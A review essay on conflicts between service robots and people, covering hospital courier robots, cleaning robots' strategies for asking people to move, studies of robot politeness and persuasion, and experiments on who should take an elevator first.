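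But some people would rather not need another person's help. Nertinger and colleagues describe a trained user who shaved himself with a partly autonomous robot. It took 54 minutes, but he still preferred it to asking a caregiver. An average such as 2.43 for shaving doesn't show preferences like his, so it makes sense to ask each patient. A participant in *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026) suggested asking, "are you comfortable with robots—yes or no?" Five participants in that study wanted a member of staff to introduce the robot. This would also let patients tell a person if they didn't want it. But a single question on admission isn't enough if the same patient would welcome a robot taking their pulse and hate one shaving them.

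### A courier that arrives at the wrong moment

A courier robot can cause discomfort by interrupting staff, even when it keeps well out of everyone's personal space. A nurse who stops to unload it loses time and may lose track of what they were doing, and keeping the robot farther away would not prevent this.

In the ethnographic study *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) examined how people behaved and talked during their ordinary work at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff in the post-partum units, which care for women who have just given birth, fitted the robot into their work and social life. Staff in the medical units resisted it, and it disrupted their work.

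The TUG, a box-like robot, carried drugs between hospital wards and announced its arrival aloud. *How do people react to a robot colleague?* reproduces staff comments about it from *New Scientist*. One post-natal worker called it "my buddy". A member of the nursing staff on the cancer ward recalled shouting at it, "Would you shut the hell up? Can't you see I'm on the phone?" Some staff kicked it. Another staff member complained of having to stand aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on".

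Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients. Boinot (2010) explains in *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, that cancer patients often had urgent needs, so staff had to drop what they were doing, for example to take someone to the operating theatre. The robot kept to its timetable regardless, and if no one was free to load it with linen, the job did not get done. Traffic and clutter in the corridors also stopped the robot. Staff on these wards therefore felt that the deliveries were not worth the interruptions and the work of rescuing the robot.

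Emergencies were rarer on the post-natal ward, and work was easier to plan. A maintenance worker who did not have to transport patients was always there to load the robot. Staff there had time to listen to the robot's announcement, so they found it harmless or even pleasant, although the same announcement had infuriated a nurse who was on the phone.

This explanation is plausible, but an observational study of one hospital cannot separate the factors involved, because the wards differed at once in their patients, pace, corridor conditions and who loaded the robot. Mutlu concluded that designers should give robots better social behaviour. The maintenance worker's role suggests another remedy, which is to have someone free to load the robot. With such a person, the cancer ward might have minded the robot's behaviour much less.

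However, if a robot waits silently until someone is free, a drug may arrive late for a patient who needs it. The robot could announce urgent deliveries aloud and send a silent message about the rest, but it would have to identify which deliveries were urgent, and the TUG could not even detect whether it was a good time to interrupt.

### What later deployments found

One survey suggests that hospital staff are tolerant of robots. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) asked 40 respondents at Sant'Andrea Hospital in Italy to rate ten videos of a robot moving among people. Acceptance averaged about 82 per cent, and the study concluded that people would tolerate even a robot that blocked their way. But the respondents only watched a robot block someone else once, and they had no work of their own to finish at the time.

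For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) spent time in the basement of a Danish hospital and interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff. The hospital had installed mobile robots in 2016 to spare the kitchen staff from hauling heavy carts of cutlery. But the robots only delayed the porters, who drove trucks through the same narrow passages. Frustrated workers switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

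Much of the annoyance came from the robots' caution. They drove slowly, often in the middle of the passage, and stopped whenever a person or object came too close. Engineers would call this yielding, but it obstructed porters behind the robot. Staff did not realise that the robots were stopping to avoid hurting anyone, so a clear signal of the reason might have reduced the irritation, though the robots would still have been in the way.

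The sabotage also caused problems for the kitchen staff, who could not tell whether a missing robot had broken down or a porter had switched it off. Of the 16 staff, 8 went back to doing some of the robots' work themselves. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup note that the hospital had not run a pilot, which might have revealed the problem before the robots were in daily use.

Two hospitals in Washington state also stopped using Moxi, a 136 kg courier robot with one arm. The hospital group MultiCare had 14 of them at the peak of its trial, according to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, but one hospital dropped them in July 2024 and another in August 2025. Nurses said the robots got lost and needed a human escort. They stopped trusting the robots with blood samples, because a late sample meant taking blood again from a critically ill patient. Management at the second hospital told staff that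 use of the robots had not been "extensive".

Nurses also objected to the robots' cost. Moxi arrived while the nurses were negotiating a contract and asking for more staff to cover their breaks. One said it was like being told that "the robots were worth spending money on; the nurses weren't". Better navigation would not have resolved that complaint, though it might have made the nurses more forgiving.

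The MultiCare trial may not be typical. Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had used Moxi whether they still did. Five said yes, and the others did not reply. The manufacturer, Diligent Robotics, reports more than 1.3 million completed tasks in over 25 hospital systems, and says its early work with MultiCare helped it improve how the robots use elevators. Its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, is one of the researchers who ran the forearm experiment.

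A pharmacist at a Missouri hospital who had doubts about the TUG robot now uses it for deliveries, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals*. But the robot saves the pharmacist a walk while interrupting staff on the wards, so a hospital that surveyed only its pharmacy would get too favourable a picture. At ChristianaCare, an American health system, the nurses who would receive the deliveries led a three-year pilot of courier robots.

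Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots in nursing are currently best suited to supporting and background roles. That makes sense for tasks near patients, but the example of the Danish porters shows that a robot in a background role can still get in somebody's way.

### Purpose and cost

In both kinds of conflict, people judged the same robot action differently depending on its purpose and who bore the burden. Chen's students were touched with the same towel in the same way, but objected more when the touch was meant to comfort them. The TUG made the same kind of delivery to every ward, and staff resented it where interruptions disrupted their work most.

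A patient washed by a robot feels the discomfort but also gets the benefit, so clearly explaining the purpose of the touch gives the patient a reason to accept it. An explanation does much less for a porter whose delay benefits the kitchen. In that case, the hospital has to reduce the inconvenience or share it more fairly, for instance by sending the robots through the basement when the porters are less busy, or by giving the porters robots that carry something for them.

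## A cleaning robot that asks people to move

A cleaning robot cannot clean a patch of floor while someone is standing on it. If it always waits for people to leave, a busy floor may stay dirty, but if it asks them to move, it interrupts them. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) compared fourteen ways for a robot to handle this conflict against a baseline of simply waiting.

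### The fifteen strategies

Three psychologists from Ulm University in Germany ran two online experiments. In the first, 61 people, most of them students, imagined stowing several pieces of luggage in a station locker while blocking a cleaner's way. In the second, 93 people with an average age of 38 imagined that they were getting something ready in their own kitchen fifteen minutes before a party, while a cleaner needed to vacuum the floor. Both situations involved time pressure, which made moving inconvenient.

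Participants first watched short videos of three robots driving towards the camera. At the station, the robots were a large industrial floor cleaner, a small Roomba vacuum cleaner and the humanoid Pepper. In the kitchen, a second humanoid, TIAGo, replaced the industrial machine. For comparison, participants also judged the same behaviour from a cleaning worker at the station, and from a household member or a domestic help at home.

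Each participant then read descriptions of five strategies, so about 20 people judged each strategy at the station and about 32 in the kitchen. They chose between moving immediately, moving, moving once they had finished their own task, and not moving. They also rated how acceptable, polite, trustworthy and frightening the behaviour was. Seven of the station strategies show the range:

| Strategy | What the robot says | Why it might work |
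|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here." | People understand what the robot is trying to do. |
| Benefit | "I clean here so you have a clean train station." It then asks the person to clear the way. | People weigh what they gain against the trouble of moving. |
| Apology | "I am sorry to bother you. Please clear the way." | Politeness softens the demand. |
| Empathy | "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." It then asks the person to clear the way. | People feel sorry for the robot. |
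| Annoyance | "Get out of the way!" (three times) | People move to make the nagging stop. |
| Command | "Step aside!" | The robot claims authority, and the message is clear. |
| Threat | "Please clear the way for me, otherwise I have to call the security service!" | People fear the consequence. |

Two other station strategies relied on an audience. In one, the robot promised to thank the person aloud so that people nearby would notice. In the other, it told the person to get out of the way and grew louder until people looked. The kitchen robot could use the foot-in-the-door technique, making a small request ("Would you please step aside?") before the real one ("Would you please leave the kitchen?"). Someone who has agreed to the first request tends to feel committed and is more likely to agree to the second. In the physical strategies, the robot lurched forward and either stopped at a safe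 distance or kept going until it touched the luggage or was 5 cm from the person's feet.

Politeness matters because any request slightly intrudes on the listener's freedom. "Would you please" signals that the listener may say no. A command omits that signal, which makes it quick and clear but may provoke reactance. *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, illustrates reactance with someone who is looking forward to an evening at home but suddenly wants to drive somewhere after hearing that a sibling might take the family car. Similarly, a robot that orders people off a patch of floor might make them want to stay.

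### What people said they would do

Babel and colleagues expected people to dislike threats and commands but obey them. Participants disliked them, as expected, but were less willing to move for the unpleasant strategies as a group than for the polite ones. The difference was modest at the station (F(2, 114) = 4.7, partial eta squared 0.08) and larger in the kitchen (F(2, 164) = 25.0, partial eta squared 0.23).

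Of the two audience strategies, public thanks worked much better. When the robot offered it, 86 per cent of people said they would move without finishing their task first. When the robot scolded people publicly, getting louder to draw attention to them, 41 per cent said this, and 11 per cent said they would not move at all. On a seven-point scale, average acceptance was 5.1 for public thanks and 2.6 for public scolding.

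Even so, most of the unpleasant strategies got more people to move than waiting did. The exceptions were the command at the station and the robot's threat in the kitchen to "go on strike". The paper is inconsistent about the kitchen command, which it reports as better than waiting in one passage but not in another.

In both places, no strategy was more acceptable than waiting. Explaining, pointing out a benefit and asking politely were about as acceptable as waiting, and they got more people to move. This is the most useful result for designers, but each strategy was judged by just 20 to 32 people, so the experiments could have missed a moderate drop in acceptance.

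People also trusted the robot less and feared it more when it used an unpleasant strategy. Part of this result follows from the method, because the researchers grouped the strategies by how good or bad most participants had found them. The "negative" group was therefore bound to score poorly on related questions such as acceptance. The compliance result doesn't have this problem, because people can dislike a demand and still obey it.

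Small changes in wording had large effects. The kitchen robot that said "Thank you for leaving the kitchen" got only 26 per cent of people to leave, about as many as the unpleasant strategies. It thanked people for something they had not agreed to do. Participants found "I would be very grateful if you could leave the kitchen" more acceptable.

In the space for other answers, nine kitchen participants wrote that they would switch the robot off if it used an unpleasant strategy. Four said they would tell a more polite robot to drive around them. At the station, two people would have obeyed the command but asked for better manners, and one would have pressed the emergency stop when the robot touched the luggage.

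Between a tenth and a third of the people who faced the harsher strategies refused to move, which Babel and colleagues describe as reactance. But someone who stays put may just be busy, and the questionnaire had no questions about anger. The nine people who wanted to switch the robot off are better evidence of reactance, because they wanted to take back control as well as finish their own task. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* offers a way to tell reactance from other reasons for not complying. If people don't respond to a robot, designers should first make its signal easier to notice and then easier to understand. If people still don't comply, as when a robot has already said "Get out of the way!" three times, reactance may be the cause, and a clearer signal is unlikely to help.

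Babel and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results. In one, two small robots used ten different strategies to influence 200 people in a guessing game. No strategy was more persuasive than the others, and people rated the threat worst. In another, a robot gave advice on saving energy, and people had more negative thoughts when it gave a command than when it made a suggestion. The effect was stronger when the robot's goal differed from theirs, as it does when a cleaning robot needs to clean the spot where somebody is standing.

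All the compliance figures are for what people said they would do after reading a sentence on a screen. The station figures are weaker still, because the waiting robot there said nothing and a person who kept loading the locker was not refusing anything. The kitchen robot always began by saying that it would like to continue vacuuming, even in the baseline, so the kitchen results better show what the wording adds once people know what the robot is trying to do.

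### Why power helped at the station and hurt at home

After each strategy, participants rated who had the power in the situation, who had the most control and who had asserted themselves. People who saw the robot as more powerful were more willing to move at the station (correlations of 0.34 to 0.61, depending on the type of strategy) but less willing in the kitchen (−0.37 to −0.49).

Babel and colleagues attribute this to social rank. A robot in a station represents the cleaning company, while the passer-by is a guest there and may feel watched. People may therefore give way to a powerful robot without approving of it, and in the station experiment acceptance and compliance were indeed uncorrelated. At home, the person owns the robot and expects it to serve, so they resist when it oversteps that role by taking charge.

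The ratings of human cleaners support this explanation. In the kitchen, participants accepted jokes, appeals to pity and threats more readily from a household member than from anyone else. They mostly judged the domestic help no differently from the robots. If people simply objected to machines giving orders, the domestic help should have scored better than the robots.

The difference may have other causes. The station robot asked people to step aside, whereas the kitchen robot usually asked them to leave the room, which is a much bigger favour just before a party. The kitchen participants were also older on average and saw a partly different set of robots. Many of them said they would move after finishing their own task. The compliance figures do not include these answers, although they are nearly the same as agreeing if the robot can wait a few minutes.

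The reversal is also a little suspicious. One of the three power questions asked who had asserted themselves, and a person who refuses to leave the kitchen would normally answer "me". People who complied should therefore have rated the robot as more powerful in both places. Scoring the scale in opposite directions in the two experiments would have produced the same reversal. There is no direct sign that this happened, and checking the raw data would settle it. Until someone repeats the comparison with the same request and the same robots in both places, the explanation based on rank is plausible but unproven.

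### Asking politely first and firmly second

People who want something often ask politely at first and become firmer if that fails. The Ulm group tested whether a robot should do the same in a virtual-reality experiment with 57 people, mostly psychology students. Each person sorted dishes onto a shelf in a virtual kitchen, with eight seconds to place each item. Whenever they ran out of time, the game added another item to the pile, so stopping for the robot made the job longer.

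When nine items were left, a humanoid robot 1.75 m tall came in, stopped beside the person and said it would like to continue cleaning there. A control group of seven heard nothing more. The other 50 heard a request and, if they had not stepped aside after ten seconds, a second one of a different kind. If that also failed, the robot waited in silence. The three kinds of request were a polite appeal, a statement of the benefit (a clean kitchen) and a command. Pairing them in every order gave six strategies, each used on eight or nine people. Everyone went through the encounter twice.

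Compliance was mostly between 40 and 60 per cent, and the strategies did not differ significantly. Each group had eight people, so one person's decision changed the rate by 12.5 percentage points, and only a very large difference would have been significant. A polite appeal followed by a command got 10 to 20 percentage points more compliance than the control group in both rounds, which is only one or two people. Stating the benefit and then commanding also did well in the first round, at over 60 per cent, but the command added nothing because nobody in that group moved after the second request.

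The order of the requests had a clearer effect on what people thought of the robot. In the first encounter, people found strategies that began with a command about one standard deviation less acceptable than those that began politely or by stating the benefit (t(47) = 3.4, p < 0.001). They also found them ruder and less trustworthy. By the second encounter, these differences were no longer significant. People may have got used to the robot, or the groups may have been too small to show a weaker effect.

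People who moved after a polite appeal alone thought better of the robot than people who ignored the appeal and then heard a command. The command may have lowered their opinion of the robot, but people heard it only if they had ignored the appeal, and those more willing to help may also have been more inclined to like the robot. The two groups did not differ in acceptance or trust before the encounter, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

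Interviews suggest that the wording mattered less than the researchers had hoped. Only 6 per cent of people gave the robot's strategy as the reason for their decision. Most had considered what they would lose or gain by moving, or whose task came first, and 61 per cent thought their own task was more important than the robot's. Someone with food on the stove will probably not move, however politely the robot asks. A few people did respond to how the robot behaved. One woman moved because it seemed determined and would otherwise "keep bugging me for another five minutes". Another had meant to step aside at once, but the robot's opening command irritated her, so she waited until it asked more nicely.

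### Meeting the same robot six times

A household robot makes the same request week after week, so a strategy that works once may become less effective. In *It Will Not Take Long!*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022) had 103 people interact with a domestic robot six times over two online sessions. The robot made a polite appeal, gave a command, or played down the size of the request. It either thanked people who complied or didn't. Participants also said whether they would have done the same for a member of their household.

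Playing down the request and then thanking people was the most effective combination. It was also the only one for which people said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a household member. People came to see the robot as more trustworthy over the encounters, so repeated requests need not reduce their goodwill.

This fits the interviews from the virtual kitchen. If people decide mainly by how much moving will inconvenience them, a robot that says the job is short addresses their main concern. The thanks also came at a better moment than in the first kitchen experiment. There, the robot presumed that the person would obey when it said "Thank you for leaving the kitchen", whereas thanking people afterwards recognises a favour they have already done. Psychologists call this positive reinforcement, a reward that makes people more likely to repeat what they did.

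The strategy depends on the robot giving accurate time estimates. Someone who is asked to leave for two minutes and finds the robot still vacuuming after twenty will probably not believe it next time. The experiment took place online, so nobody had to wait for a robot to finish. A trial in real homes could show whether the effect holds when people can compare the robot's estimate with the time it takes.

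### Recent studies of persuasion and politeness

Few experiments measure what people actually do when a robot asks for something inconvenient. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) did so with 44 students in *A Matter of Height*. After each student finished a computer task, the researcher told them the experiment was over. While they waited for their course credit, a robotic table rolled in and stopped 110 cm away, with a tablet displaying an invitation to answer 300 more questions. They could quit after every 25. An operator steered the robot, which communicated only through its movement and the text on the screen.

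Half the students met a table 95 cm tall, and half met one 132 cm tall. Similar numbers picked up the tablet (17 of 22 with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one), but those who met the short robot answered significantly more questions. Among humans, by contrast, taller people tend to have more influence. Faber and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which people followed requests more readily from a robot presented as a peer than from one presented as an authority.

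Like Babel's kitchen results, both results suggest that a robot asking a favour does better when it doesn't seem dominant. They are weaker evidence about stations, where perceived power was associated with more compliance. Filling in a questionnaire also differs from clearing a path, because the students could ignore the table without getting in its way.

In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds used a mobile robot and a robotic arm. The polite version greeted people, offered them choices and avoided imposing on them. The strict version did none of this, though it was not rude. Participants liked the robots best when they were polite and made no mistakes, but they preferred a strict robot that made no mistakes to a polite one that did. People without technical training might be more forgiving.

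A cleaning robot also makes a mistake if it asks someone to move when it could have gone round them, or asks someone to leave the kitchen and then gets stuck under the table. In both cases the person has moved for nothing, and Kumar's results suggest that an apology would not fully repair their impression of the robot. The robot should therefore make sure it needs the space before asking for it.

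Extra courtesy probably adds little once a request is polite. Kumar and colleagues report that 203 people in their earlier experiments could tell polite robots from robots that were not polite, but could not reliably distinguish two degrees of politeness. Direct speech need not be rude. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied how robots should speak in noncompliance interactions, for example when they refuse an improper order. People found direct, formal language more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal language.

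In Babel's study, "Please clear the way, as I have to clean here" is as direct as "Step aside!", since both tell the person what to do, but it adds a "please" and a reason. People probably disliked "Step aside!" because it lacked that courtesy and explanation, so a robot doesn't need to hint or apologize at length. A short sentence is also easier to understand in a noisy station.

Emotional appeals have had mixed results. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) tested four-legged animated characters that tried to influence people in three situations: throwing away rubbish, feeding the character and using a smartphone. Average reactance was between 1.81 and 2.88 on a seven-point scale, and average discomfort between 1.44 and 2.38, with no significant differences between the versions. An animal-like character can evidently show emotion without making people angry.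 But these characters appeared on a screen and could not block anyone's way, and people may expect begging from a pet but not from a floor cleaner. In Babel's station study, people trusted the self-pitying robot less than the other friendly ones.

### Guilt, humour and social pressure

A robot that tries to make people feel sorry for it, or embarrassed in front of strangers, is relying on something other than a good reason to get its way. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whom the robot works for. Babel and colleagues consider assertiveness acceptable if the user and society approve of the robot's goal and the robot never uses violence. These conditions are a sensible minimum, but they put few limits on how the robot pursues that goal. For example, most people approve of clean stations, but few would want a machine to shame them into moving.

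There is a case for letting robots use such methods. Human cleaners joke, apologise and sigh to get past people, and hardly anyone calls it manipulation. A robot that always defers may leave its owner with a dirty floor, and Babel and colleagues expect that some users who reject assertive robots at first will change their minds after watching a timid one fail. The case is much stronger in an emergency, when few people would object to a robot pretending to be scared if it got them out of a burning building. Faber and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it acted nervous and afraid.

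A cleaning robot has no such excuse, but some of its methods are more objectionable than others. The robot that calls itself "just a poor cleaner" invites sympathy for a hardship it gives no sign of suffering, and the line works only on people who half believe it. A joke is more honest because people don't take it literally. For example, Babel's station robot promised good weather tomorrow to anyone who moved. It is unclear whether jokes work, because the paper lists humour among the strategies that were neither effective nor accepted at the station, but then recommends it for public places.

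Social pressure is harder to defend, because it can fall on people who can't move right away. Someone with a walking frame, or a parent with a pram and two suitcases, may need a minute, and a robot that gets louder until strangers stare would punish them for being slow. Babel and colleagues advise that a robot in a crowded place should first check whether the person has the space, time and physical ability to move. Thanking people publicly is gentler, but it also works by making them aware that others are watching.

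The comparison with human cleaners is also limited because a worker who nags passers-by gets tired, feels embarrassed and risks a complaint to the boss, while a robot can repeat itself all day. A company can also install the same script in every station it cleans. The participants who said online that they would defy a rude robot might have stepped aside if it had been in front of them. Babel and colleagues cite experiments, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which a robot's commands effectively kept people at a task.

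If asking works, operators may also come to rely on it where the robot could have gone around. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) observed delivery robots that honked and spoke almost only at people, and silently steered around dogs, signs and boxes. One honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets but made a quiet detour around a barking dog. The study calls the expectation that people will yield "robot privilege". *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) likewise found that people consistently made way for robots, while robots rarely did the same for them. A polite voice would make giving way more pleasant, but it would still be unfair for people to do most of it.

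On the present evidence, operators would lose little if their robots didn't use pity or pressure. Public thanks got 86 per cent of people to move at the station, but the plain apology and "Thanks a lot!" did about as well. In the kitchen, the foot-in-the-door technique reached 46 per cent, roughly the average for the friendly strategies. The appeal to pity made people trust the robot less. A cleaning robot could say sorry, give its real reason and an honest estimate of the time, and thank people afterwards. If a later experiment found that guilt worked better than honesty, the objection to deceiving people would still stand, but robots that respected it would get fewer people to move.

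A useful test is whether the request would still work if the person knew why the robot chose those words. "It won't take long" passes if it is true, because the person can recognize the attempt to persuade them and still find the information useful. The appeal to pity fails because it stops being persuasive once the person remembers that the robot is a vacuum cleaner.

The virtual-reality researchers also argue that it would be a bad sign if 90 to 100 per cent of people complied with a household robot outside an emergency. In the studies they cite, about 70 per cent comply with a polite request from another person. A much higher rate for a robot could mean that people no longer felt able to refuse. This would depend on the request, though, since nearly everyone might happily lift their feet for a vacuum cleaner.

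At home, the owner can decide how pushy the robot should be. Babel and colleagues propose asking the owner a few questions when the robot is delivered to set its level of assertiveness. The robot would then have to follow the answers, even when that made its task harder. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes tests of whether a robot can reach its goal without breaking a house rule it heard earlier. It also tests how a robot handles a person standing in a doorway or using a device it needs. However, an owner's settings don't reflect guests' preferences, and passers-by in a station don't get to choose settings. The operator of a public robot should therefore choose the mildest request that works and give people an easy way to complain about it.

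## A delivery robot and a person who both want the elevator

When an elevator has room for a delivery robot or a person but not both, one of them has to wait. There is less room for compromise than when someone blocks a cleaning robot, which can clean elsewhere for five minutes until the person moves. Experimenters can set the elevator wait to the second, so they can test fairly directly whether people will accept a known delay for the sake of a robot's task.

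Babel, Hock, Kraus and Baumann tested this situation in *Human-Robot Conflict Resolution at an Elevator* (2022), an online experiment with 390 people. A humanlike, animal-like or machine-like robot asked to go first, politely or assertively, in speech or on a display. Letting it go first meant waiting 30 seconds. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (2024), Babel, Welsch and colleagues report that the polite appeal worked and people found it acceptable. They found the command rude, but it still worked for the machine-like robot, though not for the humanlike one. People may hear a curt order as an automatic announcement when it comes from a machine-like robot but as bad manners when it comes from a humanlike one.

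The robot in that experiment always went first, so it is hard to tell whether people objected to what it said or to its going first. The 2024 study varied both, along with what people expected of the robot.

### A submissive robot and a dominant one

The 335 participants were native English speakers with an average age of 42, and 93 per cent had no experience with robots. They watched videos filmed from the point of view of someone in a hurry, coming home with heavy shopping to a high-rise with one small elevator. After the person called the elevator, a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall rolled up with a food delivery. As in the game of chicken, each side did best if the other gave way. All participants first saw both possible outcomes. If the robot took the elevator, participants had to sit in front of the screen for 30 seconds before continuing.

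Some participants then read that the robot was programmed to be submissive and would give priority to humans. On average, they put the chance of the robot going first at 30 per cent. Others read that it was dominant and would not always give priority to humans, and their average estimate was 75 per cent.

Each person went through two rounds. In the first, the robot stopped beside the elevator and said nothing. In the second, it said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!" Both requests came with the same reason, that the food was urgent and would get cold. People chose who should go first, and only then did a video show the robot going in or waiting. There was no group in which a supposedly dominant robot waited, because Babel and colleagues thought nobody would build one. That left six groups of 52 to 59 people:

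| Description of the robot | Request in round two | What the robot did | Would let it go first, no request | Would let it go first, after request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| Submissive | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| Dominant | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| Submissive | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| Submissive | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
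| Dominant | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |

Expectations and the wording of the request seem to have mattered equally in Babel and colleagues' figures, although the researchers conclude that expectations mattered more. After the polite appeal, 83 per cent of those expecting a dominant robot would let it go first, compared with an average of 65 per cent of those expecting a submissive one. After the command, 65 and 53 per cent would do so. Describing the robot as dominant rather than submissive therefore raised the share by 18 percentage points with the appeal and 12 with the command. Replacing the command with the appeal also raised it by 18 points for the dominant robot and 12 for the submissive one.

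They also conclude that the appeal was no more effective than the command, because none of the three comparisons between matching groups was significant (p = 0.06, 0.08 and 0.63). But a larger share of people agreed to the appeal in all three, averaging 71 per cent against 57 per cent for the command. A single test on the pooled answers, with roughly 165 people on each side, would have found that difference significant (p of about 0.01). The appeal groups were slightly more willing before the robot spoke, so politeness itself probably accounted for about 10 of the 14 percentage points.

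Whether the robot spoke at all made the biggest difference. Willingness to yield rose by 16 to 35 points from the silent round to the round with a request, and all but the smallest of the six increases were statistically significant. But the silent round always came first, so some people may have thought it was the robot's turn the second time. The robot also said in its request that the food was urgent, and this reason may have persuaded people more than the request itself.

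A request could also irritate people. When people expected a submissive robot and it asked to go first but then waited anyway, they showed more reactance than when it waited in silence, even if it asked politely. When they expected a dominant robot, the polite request lowered reactance and raised acceptance. Politeness seems to have pleasantly surprised people who expected the robot to push in, while those who expected it to give way seem to have found the request an unwelcome surprise.

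### Why acceptance fell and compliance did not

In the silent round, people accepted the supposedly submissive robot significantly less if it went first than if it waited (t = 5.93, p < 0.001). But they were about equally willing to let it go first either way. Babel and colleagues suggest that breaking people's expectations reduces acceptance but not compliance.

The order of the questions explains most of this. People chose before the robot moved and rated it afterwards. Both groups had read the same description and seen the same video before choosing, so the robot's later behaviour could not have affected their choice. The second round is a slightly better test because people had already seen what the robot did in the first. Those who had watched it break its promise were 6 points less willing to grant its appeal and 6 points more willing to obey its command. With fewer than 60 people in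 each group, both differences could easily be chance.

Acceptance fell mainly among people who had wanted to go first. When the robot appealed politely and then went in regardless, their acceptance averaged −1.20, against 0.42 for people who had agreed to wait, and their reactance averaged 5.60, against 2.43. The pattern was much the same after the command. One explanation is that the robot ignored these people's refusal, while the others had already given up the elevator. But people who dislike robots may also be more likely both to refuse and to give low ratings. Comparing these refusers with refusers whose robot waited would help to separate the two explanations, but Babel and colleagues don't report that comparison.

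The video format gave the robot an unfair advantage because participants could not step in front of it. It also meant that whether they had to wait depended on their group's video, not their choice. An attentive participant might have noticed this by the second round.

After each robot video, participants also said what they would do if a human courier behaved the same way. In three of the groups, they were significantly more willing to give way to the human, by 18 to 22 percentage points. For example, 86 per cent would have let a polite human go first, compared with 68 per cent for the polite robot. The real gap may be smaller, because the human was imaginary and nobody lost 30 seconds by letting the courier go first.

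### At real elevators

In *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 30 people in Korea waited at an elevator with a real delivery robot, 69 cm tall, which a researcher steered by remote control. The person and the robot had to board separately. In one version, the robot arrived first but let the person board. In another, the person arrived first and boarded first. In the third, the person arrived first, but the robot moved ahead when the doors opened and took the elevator.

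People's acceptance of the robot averaged 5.20 out of 7 when it gave up its place, 5.31 when it kept to the order of arrival, and only 4.10 when it cut in. The first two scores did not differ significantly, so people mainly wanted the robot not to cut in and did not accept it more when it gave up its turn. However, the person boarded first in both of those versions. The experiment did not include a robot that arrived first and then took its turn, so it did not test whether people give a robot the same place in a queue as anyone else. The instructions also told participants to wait if the robot moved first, so the study did not measure how many would have blocked it.

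In Babel's and Kim's experiments, the robot either went first or let the person go first. A robot at a real elevator also has to show which it will do. *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators* (Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) found that people judged robots differently from humans on priority and distance, and preferred robots that behaved in a recognisably machine-like way. *Investigating the Integration of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors* (Gallo, Bioche and colleagues, 2023) followed this up with a Wizard-of-Oz study at an elevator. According to *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, NAVER LABS Europe's overview of its own work, participants liked a robot that always waited in the same spot because they could see it and predict what it would do, but they still wanted it to adapt when the situation changed.

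Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Waiting for the Elevator*, trained a small neural network to choose where a robot should wait. Simple rules were not enough because they conflict. For example, a robot should not stand in front of the doors, but it should wait where it can see inside. Experts marked suitable waiting areas in 125 computer-generated scenes, once for a robot that yields and once for a robot that goes first. When NAVER LABS Europe tried the approach on a real robot, people could often tell from its position and movement whether it was yielding or claiming priority. If it was claiming priority, though, they expected a clearer signal to justify going first. They also read meaning into accidental movements. When the robot paused for safety reasons, for example, some people reconsidered and took back their priority.

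The laboratory also tested deliberate signals. The robot rolled slowly backwards with pulsing blue lights to yield, and edged forwards with an alert sound to claim the elevator. Most people understood both signals. They found yielding polite. They found claiming the elevator quicker but more aggressive, and thought it justified only when the robot's task was urgent.

In a larger elevator, the person and the robot can ride together, which these experiments did not allow. In *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators* (2025), researchers at Mitsubishi Electric had 31 people share a hotel elevator with a delivery robot. The robot was silent, but a loudspeaker beside the doors announced that it was coming and asked people to board first. With the announcements, people liked the elevator and the robot more, thought both were safer, and felt the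 wait was shorter. Coloured lights did not improve people's impressions and made the wait seem longer.

Sharing an elevator with a robot still delays people. The hotel elevator's doors took an average of 42.5 seconds to close after opening, longer than the wait Babel's participants faced for the next ride. Kim, Bak and Kim (2024), in *Which Robot Do You Prefer When Boarding an Elevator*, surveyed 374 office workers who already had robots in their building. The robot's boarding time and position both affected their satisfaction, but how competent it seemed mattered most. People who meet robots every day may care less about how polite a robot is than about whether it boards without holding everyone up.

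### Should the robot or the person adapt?

These results have led to a dispute about whether robots or people should adapt. Designers could build robots that give way, as people seem to expect, or people could learn to let some robots go first.

The case for robots that give way rests partly on people's expectation that they will. Of Babel's 335 participants, only six saw the delivery robot as a friend, a colleague or a pet. Nearly everyone else called it a machine, an assistant, a tool or a servant. If people expect a robot like that to wait, one that pushes in will lose its operator goodwill. The case also assumes that making the robot wait does little harm. *The Human Behind the Robot* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024) quotes a survey respondent who said, "The robot can wait. I am a human." A robot doesn't get tired, whereas the person with the shopping does, and that person neither ordered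 the food nor agreed to meet a robot.

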